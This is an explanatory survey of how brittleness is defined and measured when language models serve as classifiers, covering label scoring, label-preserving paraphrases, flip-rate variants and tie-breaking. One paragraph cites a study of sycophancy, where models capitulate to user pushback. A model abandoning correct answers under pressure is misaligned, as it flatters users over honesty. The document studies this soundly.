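# Defining and measuring brittleness in language models used as classifiers

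## Language models as classifiers and what it means to call one brittle

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a film review as positive, neutral or negative, or a news story as world, sports, business or technology. A classifier is brittle when changing the input in a way that doesn't affect the correct label still changes its answer or the probabilities behind that answer. If it labels "the movie was good" as positive but "the film was good" as neutral, it has reacted to a difference that is irrelevant to the task.

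People now use general-purpose language models for much of this work because one model can handle many classification tasks, and each task needs only a written request instead of a labelled training set. But the same request can be written in many ways, and the answer should not depend on which one the user types.

### From next-token probabilities to a label

To continue a passage, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. This computation doesn't involve labels, so using the model as a classifier requires a label set, a prompt template, and a rule for reading a label off the output.

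The label set is the list of permitted answers. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) includes 22 English classification datasets; about half have two labels, and one, on banking queries, has 77. The template is a fixed text with a slot for the material to classify. A typical one gives an instruction ("Determine the sentiment of this review"), lists the labels, inserts the review and ends with a cue such as "Sentiment:".

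Some templates leave most of that out. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten full instruction prompts with ten minimal ones, which follow the style of the 2020 GPT-3 paper and contain no instruction or list of labels. On a two-label sentiment dataset, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 85.4% accuracy with the instruction prompts and 69.2% with the minimal ones. The standard deviation across prompts was 4.3 points for the instruction prompts and 7.3 for the minimal ones. They conclude that a good part of the prompt sensitivity in the literature comes from prompts that never specified the task. That can't explain all of it, since the instruction prompts did worse than the minimal ones on a news-topic dataset when the researchers compared label probabilities.

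There are two common ways to read off the label. The first is to score the label tokens. The evaluator looks at the model's probabilities for the token right after the prompt, keeps only those that belong to labels, and divides each by their sum:

p(y|x) = P(y | prompt) / Σ P(y′ | prompt), where the sum runs over all labels y′ in the set.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.48 to "positive", 0.24 to "neutral" and 0.08 to "negative", with the remaining 0.20 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The three label probabilities sum to 0.80, so dividing each by 0.80 renormalises them to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

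In practice, a label may match several different tokens, such as "Yes" and a lower-case "yes" preceded by a space. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining the predictions of such classifiers, handles this by adding up the probabilities of all the matching tokens before normalising. A label may also be several tokens long, in which case the evaluator scores each token given the prompt and the tokens before it, adds up the log probabilities, and picks the label with the highest total. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) traces this practice, too, to the GPT-3 paper.

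Renormalising discards information, such as the 0.20 in the example. Raw probabilities of 0.0048, 0.0024 and 0.0008 would have produced the same 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Pecher and colleagues found that minimal prompts often leave the labels with tiny probabilities, so that the choice among them is close to random. *The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) describes a related loss. If the model puts its probability on "thrilling" but the only permitted labels are Joy and Sadness, the evidence in the near-synonym is lost and the permitted labels look more certain than they should. On a dataset of 28 emotions, the standard formula gave the small model Qwen-3-1.7B a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.57. Crediting each label with the probability of its near-synonyms reduced the error to about 0.07. So p(y|x) is best read as the model's split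 among the labels, assuming that one of them comes next.

The second way is to let the model write an answer and search the text for a label. Pecher and colleagues assign a label only if exactly one appears. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) put more than 60 million simple set-membership questions to seven models and asked for one-word answers. It searched the replies for "yes" or "true" and for "no" or "false", and counted the roughly 0.14% that contained neither answer or both as errors. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) instead added an extra label, N/A, for replies that name no valid class.

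Generation is often the only option with commercial models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, ranks answers by likelihood for open-weight models but uses generated text for closed ones, whose probabilities are not accessible. A single generated answer supplies a label but no probabilities, so it can reveal a changed answer but not a probability shift too small to change the answer. The choice of method can also alter the measured result.

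### Items, variants, argmax and margin

An item is a question or text to classify, regardless of its wording. A variant is an altered version of an item, such as a paraphrase. The input x is everything the model receives, including the template. The predictive distribution p(y|x) is the probabilities the model assigns to the labels given x.

The argmax is the label with the highest probability, and evaluators normally take it as the model's prediction. The margin is the gap between the top label and the runner-up. For probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the margin is 0.30. Some authors use log-probabilities, where the same gap is ln 0.60 − ln 0.30, or about 0.69, so a margin is hard to interpret without knowing its scale. Renormalising changes the probability margin, from 0.24 to 0.30 in the example above, but it leaves the log margin and the argmax unchanged because it preserves the ratios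 between label probabilities.

An invented example illustrates these quantities. The item is a remark from a film review, along with two paraphrases of it. The possible labels are positive, neutral and negative, and the correct label is positive.

| Input | Text | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The plot drags in places, but I would happily watch it again. | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
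| Paraphrase A | Although the story is slow at times, I'd gladly see it again. | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Paraphrase B | I would happily watch it again, even if the plot drags here and there. | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

### Which part of the prompt changes

Both paraphrases alter the text to be classified and leave the template unchanged. But the model receives one continuous prompt, so any part of it can affect the answer, and researchers have varied nearly every part.

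*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompts for multiple-choice questions by rewording the instruction, swapping words for near-synonyms, adding small spelling mistakes and restating the task in logically equivalent form. It also changes separators, spacing and capitals, replaces the letters A to D with numbers or symbols, and shuffles the options. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adds changes that are even less relevant to the task, such as a persona or an emotional phrase in the prompt, or stray quotation marks and blank lines around it.

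Very small edits to a prompt can change a model's answer. Errica and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5 classifies a question by what it asks about, and adding a grammatical article to the description of one class disrupts the prediction. In experiments by Hergert and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly when asked whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East", but incorrectly when Clubs and Spades were swapped.

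How much a model's answers change depends on which part of the prompt is changed. Kamal and colleagues ran four model families with random sampling switched off and recorded, for each item and type of change, the share of variants that received the most common answer. The average was 0.913 for paraphrased instructions and 0.407 for shuffled options. Such comparisons have to match answers by the option's meaning rather than its letter, because a model that chooses "positive" both times may well answer A the first time and C the second.

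Brittleness to the prompt also differs in practice from brittleness to the input text. A developer writes the instruction, format and option order once, and changing any of them affects every item in the dataset. The developer can avoid this kind of brittleness in production by keeping the prompt unchanged. But other people write the text to classify, such as reviews or support tickets, and its wording varies from item to item for as long as the system runs, so the developer can't hold it constant.

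### What the definition requires

Brittleness is how much a model's prediction changes when someone alters its input without changing the correct label. *Prediction* here means both the argmax and the probabilities, because the probabilities can change a lot even when the argmax stays the same.

*TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing deep-learning classifiers in general, uses nearly the same idea, that a robust classifier should give consistent predictions for altered versions of one example. An alteration that shifts the model's estimated label probabilities exposes a brittle decision boundary, which is the line in the input space where the predicted label changes. *TestifAI* treats each alteration as a metamorphic relation, a software-testing term for a known relation between the outputs that two related inputs should produce. In this case, the outputs should match.

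Testing this way needs no answer key. The tester has to check that the correct label is the same for both inputs, but does not have to know what that label is. Errica and colleagues emphasize this advantage, since labelled data is often hard to get. The method also works for questions that have no correct label. Kamal and colleagues used survey items about politics and values, and tested only whether the model kept its own answer when an item was presented in another form.

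### Where the word comes from

Expert systems were called brittle before language models existed. These programs encode a specialist's knowledge, usually as hand-written rules. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not detect when a case was beyond their limits. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections and did about as well as experts when used as intended. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before then.

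Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted McCarthy's complaint and described brittleness as what happens when software meets problems its builders did not foresee. Their remedy was a very large store of everyday knowledge. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) keeps this sense of the word, describing a brittle component as one that works very well within some bounds and breaks easily outside them. By then critics had also applied the word to trained systems, and *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) holds that brittleness applies equally to systems that learn from large amounts of data.

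The meaning of "brittle" shifts somewhat when the word is applied to prompt wording. MYCIN failed on a case outside its scope, while a language model that changes its answer because two suits swapped places in a list fails well inside its scope, on a question it had just answered correctly. Hergert and colleagues also draw the link to expert systems, and add that language models are brittle "from different aspects". The language model's failure is in one way odder, since no gap in its knowledge of the subject explains it.

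### Neighbouring terms

Authors also use the terms *prompt sensitivity*, *consistency* and *robustness*, and the boundaries between them are loose. Romanou and colleagues treat sensitivity to prompt variants and brittleness as the same thing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a thesis on training models to resist changes of wording, uses "prompt brittleness", "sensitivity" and "robustness" side by side. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six years of work on consistency and found no agreed definition, and some definitions that contradicted each other. The definition closest to brittleness is semantic consistency, which requires that f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same thing.

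The loose vocabulary makes numbers from different papers hard to compare. Kamal and colleagues score consistency as the share of variants that agree with the majority answer. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) count a model as robust on an item only if its outputs agree under all 24 configurations, some of which change the sampling temperature and not just the wording. If 23 of 24 answers match, the item scores 0.96 under the first method and zero under the second. Errica and colleagues apply *sensitivity* to rephrasings of one prompt, but use *consistency* to mean how alike the model's predictions are for different items that share a correct label.

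Robustness has the widest range of meanings of the three terms. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, present it as the complement of brittleness and report that most language research had taken it to mean that a model's decision stays the same under small edits, such as replacing or deleting a word. They argue for a broader notion that includes coping with negation. In their view, a robust sentiment classifier must change its answer when "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good". Because that edit changes the correct label, a model fails by keeping its answer, which is a different kind of mistake from changing its answer when the correct label stays the same.

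## Which changes to an input preserve its correct label

Swapping two card suits in a list preserves the input's correct label, while negating a film review changes it. Many edits are harder to judge, and the accuracy of a brittleness score depends on how well the tester judges them.

Let ℓ(x) be the correct label of an input x for some task, and let T be a change to the input. T is label-preserving for x if

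ℓ(T(x)) = ℓ(x).

A change T to an input x is semantics-preserving if T(x) means the same as x. Neither this definition nor that of label preservation depends on the model, so the tester has to decide from the text and the task whether T meets each one before looking at any prediction.

Requiring a changed input to keep its meaning is usually stricter than requiring it to keep its label. For example, "The plot drags in places, but I would happily watch it again" could become "Slow in the middle, but I've already booked to see it a second time". The new version adds a fact, so the meaning differs, but the review is still positive. Requiring only the same label is too loose, however, because it would allow replacing the whole review with "A masterpiece". A classifier that is more confident about "A masterpiece" than about the original is not brittle, because the two texts differ in how positive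 they are. Researchers therefore add conditions that tie the variant to the original.

Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the label set. Changing "I would happily watch it again" to "I wouldn't mind watching it again" leaves a review positive if the only choices are positive and negative. If neutral is also a choice, the correct label may well change.

### Four criteria

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) uses paraphrases of commonsense reasoning problems. In one of its tasks, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether a further sentence (the update) makes the hypothesis more or less likely. The paraphrases change only the update. A paraphrase is acceptable if it has the same correct label, does not contradict the context, and stays consistent with the situation in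 the original. It may add small details. For example, in a problem about whether a man at a grocery checkout is smiling, "The man got a discount" can become "The man saved 10% with a coupon".

In one problem from their table of accepted and rejected paraphrases, two men are carrying skateboards, and the hypothesis is that they are going to a skate park. The update is that both men are adjusting their wheels as they walk. "As they stride along, both men are changing the settings on their wheels" is admissible, but "While walking the men re-wax their boards" is not. Re-waxing arguably supports the hypothesis just as well, so the label may still be correct, but it is a different activity. Another rejected paraphrase seems to change the label. The hypothesis is that it's okay to cancel a job interview, and the update, "You are too lazy to get out of bed", weakens it. In the rejected version the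 person is feeling sick, which is a good reason to cancel.

The researchers used these conditions to build a dataset called ParaNLU. They chose 1,000 problems, 250 from each of four sources, to cover a range of difficulty. Three crowdworkers each wrote three paraphrases of every problem, and the interface showed the word overlap with the original to encourage variety. One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase in context, and 7,782 passed. If every worker delivered all three, there were 9,000 paraphrases and about one in seven failed, even though the workers had been given the rules. A second researcher and two outside annotators also judged a sample of 100. Agreement among all four checkers was 0.81 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

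Romanou and colleagues accept a change if it leaves the expected gold answer (the answer in the benchmark's key) the same and does not remove information needed to reach it. They call such changes semantics-preserving, but their criterion permits shifts in style and formality and is in practice closer to label preservation than to equal meaning. The second condition is needed because damaging a question does not alter the answer key. If someone deletes a quantity from a maths problem, the key still lists the old answer, though nobody could now work it out.

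A third criterion is two-way entailment, which requires that each version of the input be true whenever the other is. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to reworded medical exam questions, using three models trained to estimate the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neither. At least two of the models must give entailment a probability of at least 0.85, and contradiction a low probability, in both directions.

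They chose entailment because the usual automatic check, which compares embeddings (numerical vectors that represent the two texts), can miss a negation. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as very similar. This problem also weakens one piece of evidence from Romanou and colleagues, an average embedding similarity of 0.962 between their originals and variants, because a variant can score high even if its meaning is reversed.

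Entailment tests seem to accept few bad variants. Alkaeed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write ten rewordings for each of 200 questions. Of these 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed the entailment test, and 1,761 remained after review by two judge models and a clinician. But the reviewers saw only rewordings that had passed, so the study does not show how many of the other 224 were also fine. There may have been quite a few, since Srikanth and colleagues tried entailment models for ParaNLU and found them too strict. In their example, saving 10% with a coupon entails getting a discount, but not the reverse, so an acceptable paraphrase fails the test in one direction.

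Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a text can have several readings. They write p(z|x) for the probability that x has the interpretation z. A change from x to x′ is semantics-preserving if

p(z|x′) ≈ p(z|x),

where total variation measures the closeness. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and runs from 0 to 1. If the correct label depends on the text only through its interpretation, the correct label probabilities can move by no more than the interpretation probabilities do. So this criterion protects the whole distribution over labels, as well as the top one. Its weakness is practical: nobody observes z directly, and the definition sets no threshold for "≈".

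### Hard cases

The criteria agree on most ordinary paraphrases. The invented examples below are less straightforward. The verdicts on them apply if the first two questions are about numbers, the third is multiple choice, and the last two texts are to be classified by sentiment.

| Change | Label, context and situation | Gold answer and information | Two-way entailment | Same interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
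| "Is 7 greater than 5?" → "Is 7 graeter than 5?" | Passes | Passes | Uncertain | Passes |
| "What is 1/2 of 3/4?" → "What is 1/2 3/4?" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Options "Paris, Rome" → "Rome, Paris" | Passes | Passes | Does not apply | Passes |
| "The hotel was inexpensive." → "The hotel was cheap." | Can fail | Can fail | Can pass | Can fail |
| "You have never seen a film like this." → "No other film compares to this." | Passes | Passes | Uncertain | Fails |

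Most readers repair a light misspelling of "greater than" without noticing, but Romanou and colleagues found that heavier damage, such as splitting or modifying the phrase, can change the logic of a question. Checking variants for entailment can also introduce errors, because the models that judge entailment are themselves text classifiers and a harmless typo may change their output. If it does, the tester discards a valid variant because a model was brittle to it, and the remaining variants are easier than they should be.

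If "of" is deleted from between the two fractions, a reader could multiply them, add them, or read them as a list. The answer key still has 3/8, but the question no longer determines that answer. Deleting "to" can be worse because the result can be fluent English with a different meaning, which gives the tester no sign that the edit went wrong. For example, "The price rose to $20" becomes "The price rose $20".

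Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question preserves the correct answer if answers are matched by content, unless one option refers to others by position, as "both A and B" does. Entailment between statements is of little use here. Alkaeed and colleagues tested only the question text and kept the options in a fixed order.

Changing a word can preserve the facts a sentence asserts but change its correct sentiment label. "Inexpensive" and "cheap" can describe the same price, so sentences that differ only in these words may entail each other, but "cheap" can also suggest poor quality. Automatic word substitution makes unintended label changes more likely. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that embeddings often place "good" and "bad" close together, so a method that swaps words for their neighbours can reverse the sentiment.

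The original in the last example is ambiguous. Suppose 60% of readers take "You have never seen a film like this" as praise and 40% as a warning, while 95% take the reworded version as praise. The change preserves the majority label, which is positive both times, but it shifts the distribution of interpretations by a total variation of 0.35. A model that raises its probability for "positive" from 0.60 to 0.95 is responding correctly to the text, yet a measure based on probabilities would still record a shift of 0.35. A test that counts changed labels therefore only needs variants that keep the correct label, but a test that compares probabilities needs variants that also keep the share of readers who choose each interpretation.

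### How many variants turn out to be invalid

Romanou and colleagues checked the four kinds of edit they considered most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. Their default typo setting has a 50% chance of altering each word but leaves equations unchanged. Three expert annotators examined 35 samples for each combination of benchmark and edit. They judged whether the edit had changed or removed crucial information, so that the gold answer no longer reliably followed, and if so, what kind of information was affected. GPT-5 then applied the same procedure to 100 samples per combination, for a total of 2,400 cases across six benchmarks and four edits.

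GPT-5 flagged five failures, in which the edit changed the correct label, so the paper reports that about 99.8% of labels were preserved. All five failures came from two benchmarks and two kinds of edit. These form at most four combinations of 100 cases each, so the average failure rate across the affected combinations was at least 1.25%.

The 99.8% figure comes from GPT-5, and the annotators were probably less lenient. They agreed with each other in 89.2% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.714 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.833, both of which correct for chance. If the 89.2% is agreement between pairs of annotators, a pair split in about 11% of cases, and in each split at least one of them thought the edit had done damage. Annotators must then have flagged at least 5% of the variants on average, compared with GPT-5's 0.2%. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators in 94% of cases, which is only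 weak evidence that it catches the damage they see, because a judge that nearly always answers "preserved" will agree with people most of the time while missing most of that damage.

The team rated paraphrases separately for quality, on a scale from 1 to 5. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. To check that annotators were using the whole scale, the team mixed in deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample. Exact agreement was 0.902. These ratings are encouraging, but a paraphrase can be good in general without preserving the answer to a particular question.

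### What invalid variants do to a score

Suppose a share e of variants have a different correct label from their originals. A perfect classifier changes its prediction on exactly those variants, so its flip rate, the share of input and variant pairs with different predicted labels, is e. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything has a flip rate of zero. These invalid variants therefore make the perfect classifier look more brittle than one that ignores the text.

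For an ordinary model, let f be its flip rate on valid variants and g its flip rate on invalid ones. The measured rate F is a weighted average of the two:

F = (1 − e)f + eg.

The tester wants f but observes F. Solving for f gives

f = (F − eg) / (1 − e).

Since g is between 0 and 1, f is at most F/(1 − e) and at least (F − e)/(1 − e), or zero if that is negative. If the measured flip rate is 8% and 0.2% of variants are invalid, the true rate is between about 7.8% and 8.0%, so the contamination hardly matters. If 5% are invalid, the true rate is between about 3.2% and 8.4%, so two models whose scores differ by a few points can't be ranked with any confidence.

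Invalid variants distort stricter scores more. Suppose a model counts as stable on an item only if it gives the same answer to the original and all ten variants. If each variant independently has a 5% chance of being invalid, a perfect classifier would count as unstable on about 40% of items (1 − 0.95¹⁰), because at least one of their variants would be invalid. If that chance were 0.2%, it would count as unstable on about 2% of items.

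Checking every variant reduces e, but an overly strict check tends to remove the variants that differ most from the original. Srikanth and colleagues found that human paraphrases differed more from the originals in wording and syntax than paraphrases from two language models did. On three of the four data sources, the classifier RoBERTa was less consistent on the human paraphrases. A filter that keeps only close rewordings could therefore make a model look more consistent than it would be on the variety of language people write.

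### Whether people change their answers too

So far the ideal has been a model whose predictions don't change at all. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested whether people meet that standard. The study gave people and five open-weight models the same instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Each task had a base instruction and nine altered versions. Ten people answered for every combination of text and instruction, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. Each model answered 100 times, with random sampling.

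The researchers then compared the answers under each altered instruction with those under the base instruction, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The human figure barely depended on what had changed, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across instructions, against 0.14 for the models, so the higher average may not mean that people are more brittle. On the offensiveness task, changing "or" to "and" in the list of labels gave 0.31 for people and between 0.03 and 0.10 for the models. Replacing the five labels with a seven-point scale gave 0.35 for people and between 0.35 and 0.57 for the models.

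Much of the human figure is probably sampling noise. Two groups of ten people would give different answers even to identical instructions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that having only ten human answers, compared with 100 model answers, may inflate the human divergence. They therefore tested whether each altered instruction had a statistically significant effect on people. On offensiveness, five of the nine did: reversing the order of the labels, two replacements of the label set, adding definitions, and asking for a confidence score. On emotion, three did: misspelling the labels, replacing them, and asking people to take care. The tests may overstate the evidence because they treat answers to different texts as independent, although each person rated about 20 texts. Still, it would be surprising if all eight effects were false positives.

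Some of these alterations do not preserve the label. A seven-point scale has different labels from a five-point one, so "the same label" has no meaning until someone decides how the two scales correspond. Reversing the order of the labels is a better test, because a text is no more offensive when "very offensive" comes first in the list. People who change their answers because the order changed are making a mistake that a model should not reproduce.

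It is less clear whether the request to take care preserves the correct label. It shifted people's answers on the emotion task but had little effect on the models, whose divergences were between 0.04 and 0.09. In subjective tasks like this one, the correct label is often what annotators choose when they follow the instructions. If more careful annotators choose differently, the correct distribution of answers has changed, and a model whose answers stay the same becomes a less accurate substitute for them.

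*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, across 64 prompts per text, a model's answers generally varied more on texts where the three human coders disagreed, although the strength and direction of the pattern depended on the model. A model's answers should not change when the item has a settled answer and someone has checked the variants. For disputed items, it is fairer to compare how much the model's answers change with how much people's answers change under the same variation, using as many human answers as model answers.

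## Counting a change in the predicted label

The simplest measure of brittleness compares two predicted labels. Let ŷ(x) be the argmax for an input x, and let x′ be a variant of x. The flip indicator is

flip(x, x′) = 1 if ŷ(x) ≠ ŷ(x′), and 0 otherwise.

In the film-review example, the top label is positive for both the original and paraphrase A, so that pair scores 0. The top label for paraphrase B is neutral, so the pair of the original and paraphrase B scores 1.

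Like other tests of brittleness, this one needs no answer key. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, use the same indicator for models that judge whether an AI agent's actions complied with a written safety policy. They reword the policy, keep the record of the agent's actions fixed, and check whether the verdict changes. (They also subtract the rate at which verdicts change when the identical prompt runs again.)

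A flip still means that at least one prediction is wrong, because the two inputs share a correct label. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) derives a ceiling from this fact. The model answers each multiple-choice question once for every rotation of its K options, and the question counts as a flip if the chosen option, matched by its text, changes between rotations. Each flipping question contributes at least one wrong answer, so a model with accuracy A across all rotations can flip on at most a share K(1 − A) of questions. With four options and 95% accuracy, the ceiling is 20%.

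The reverse doesn't hold, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer never flips.

### Different measures under one name

Many papers report a "flip rate", but they don't all define it the same way. Some count every change of label. Others count only changes in whether the answer is correct, only changes from correct to incorrect, or only changes to the opposite label. The table applies all four rules to possible predictions for the film review, whose correct label is positive. Positive and negative are opposites, and neutral has no opposite.

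| Prediction for original → variant | Any change | Change in correctness | Correct to incorrect | Opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive → neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| positive → negative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| neutral → positive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| neutral → negative | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative → positive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that made each of these changes once would have five, four, two or two flips, depending on the rule. The change from neutral to negative counts as a flip only under the broadest rule, because the model is wrong both times. With only two labels, every change of label also changes whether the prediction is correct.

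In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed copies of themselves, keeping the input the same. They counted a flip whenever an answer changed from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because free-text answers rarely match exactly and partly because users may care less about such changes. Including them would have raised the number of flips by 19% on HellaSwag, 41% on ARC and 43% on MMLU, all multiple-choice benchmarks.

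The omission matters most for weak models, which have more wrong answers to move between. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put paraphrased questions to 13 models. They scored the maths answers twice, once with the labels "correct" and "incorrect" and once with each distinct number as its own label. On the benchmark MATH-500, Llama-3-8B answered 30% of the original questions correctly. On average, 91.7% of its answers to a question shared the most common label under the two-label scoring, but only 60.0% did when each number was its own label. For Qwen-3 32B, which answered 92.5% of the original questions correctly, the two figures were 96.5% and 93.7%.

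Counting changes in both directions also reveals instability that a comparison of accuracies would miss. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared a one-billion-parameter model's answers under the usual scoring of a science benchmark and under a paraphrase-based alternative. In English, 149 answers went from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right. These changes affected about 10% of the questions, but accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. In Spanish the counts were 124 and 126, and accuracy barely changed.

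In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) study what happens when a user pushes back on an answer. They want changes from wrong to right counted separately from changes from right to wrong, because a single flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. Their objection is weaker for rewording. A user who pushes back may give the model a reason to reconsider, but a paraphrase doesn't, so an answer that becomes right only after a paraphrase is also a sign of brittleness. The direction still matters to anyone who wants to know whether the rewording made the model less accurate.

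### A relaxed and a strict rate

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, calculated two flip rates from the same predictions. They tested six classifiers on natural language inference, in which a classifier labels a premise as entailing a hypothesis, contradicting it, or doing neither (neutral). All six were trained on the MultiNLI dataset and were smaller and more specialised than today's chat models.

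For each classifier, they kept only the items it had labelled correctly. A language model reworded each hypothesis, changing "Sweat built up upon his face", for example, to "The sweat had built up on his face". They collected five rewordings per hypothesis, accepting each only if the classifier under test predicted that it and the original entailed each other. Two annotators judged 99% of a sample of 100 rewordings to be equivalent to the originals.

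The relaxed rate is the share of items on which at least one of the five rewordings changed the label. The strict rate counts only changes between entailment and contradiction. On MultiNLI, the relaxed rate averaged 12.9% and the strict rate 6.6%. The researchers concluded from this that about half of the changes went to the opposite label.

That conclusion depends on how they treated neutral items. Neutral has no opposite, so they counted any change away from it as strict. Their breakdown by correct label shows how much difference this makes:

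| Correct label | Relaxed rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| Neutral | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Contradiction | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| All | 12.9% | 6.6% |

Of the items that changed, only about a fifth of those correctly labeled entailment ever changed to contradiction, and about a third of those correctly labeled contradiction ever changed to entailment. Neutral items account for roughly two thirds of the overall strict rate, so complete reversals were much rarer than that rate suggests.

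An advantage of using the classifier to approve its own test items is that every flip is an inconsistency in its own predictions, since it treated two hypotheses as equivalent and then labelled them differently. But the filter, like any entailment check, can discard valid rewordings that a model is brittle to, so the flip rates probably understate how often rewordings in general change the label.

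On two datasets that the classifiers had not trained on, the averages rose to 23.7% under the relaxed measure and 15.8% under the strict one. One of them, ANLI, is deliberately difficult. Accuracy on it ranged from 27% to 53%, and guessing among three labels would give about 33%. Many of the correct answers that Arakelyan and colleagues started from were therefore probably lucky guesses, which are likely to change easily.

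### When the label is a generated number

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, count only changes from correct to incorrect answers. They built 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. In 341 pairs, the characters have different names in the variant. In the other 336, the numbers are in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Three models answered both versions with random sampling switched off and wrote the final answer after a fixed marker.

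This is classification only in a loose sense, because there is no list of permitted labels. The model generates text, and a program searches that text for a number, which serves as the label. Checking the number against the answer key reduces the label to one of two values, correct or incorrect.

| Model | All pairs | Changed names | Changed number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
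| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The denominator appears to be all 677 pairs. In a later experiment on repairing the failures, Han and colleagues list 305 flipped problems for Mistral and 195 for Qwen, which are 45.1% and 28.8% of 677. A problem whose original version the model got wrong therefore stays in the denominator but can never count as a flip. This lowers the rate for weaker models, which have fewer correct answers that can flip. Arakelyan and colleagues avoid this effect by dividing only by the number of items the model answered correctly.

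The choice of denominator can change the reported rate severalfold. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-3 1.7B answered 65 of 385 factual questions correctly in their original wording. The reported rates imply that for 22 of those 65, the majority answer across wordings was no longer correct. Those 22 are 34% of the questions first answered correctly, but 6% of all questions.

The number-format rates are surprisingly high for such small edits. If 43.8% of the pairs went from correct to incorrect, then Llama-3-8B got at least 43.8% of the reformatted problems wrong. When Faghih and colleagues paraphrased entire GSM8K problems, Llama-3-8B averaged 71.4% accuracy, so it got only about 29% wrong. Differences in the prompts and the selection of problems may explain some of the gap. The way the program reads the answers may also contribute. If a question contains "5 dollars", the model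 may repeat that format in its answer, and a program that handles "5 dollars" worse than "5" would mark correct arithmetic as wrong. Faghih and colleagues guard against this by converting equivalent numbers to a single form before comparing them.

### Ties, refusals and unreadable answers

The flip indicator requires every input to have exactly one top label. When two labels tie, the evaluator needs a rule to choose between them, and that rule can create or hide flips.

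Ties are common when a model gives coarse scores. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested a method in which a model is shown one answer option at a time and scores it from 0 to 100. Three of the four models overwhelmingly gave multiples of five. On MMLU, tie-breaking decided whether the answer was correct for 4.9% of questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 12.7% with GPT-4.1 mini, 18.8% with Qwen 2.5 7B and 21.2% with Llama-3.1-8B.

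Suppose two options both score 80. If ties go to the option listed first, swapping the two produces a flip even though neither score has changed. If ties are broken at random, a flip can occur with no change to the input. Hanna and Feng instead used a fixed rule based on the text of the options. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which describes a method for fine-tuning language models, ranks options by their average log-probability per token and breaks ties by total log-probability, then alphabetically.

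A fixed rule for breaking ties makes the result reproducible, but the rule is arbitrary. If neutral and positive tie at 0.50, a rule that uses alphabetical order selects neutral. A variant that moves 0.01 of probability to positive then counts as a flip, while one that moves 0.01 to neutral does not.

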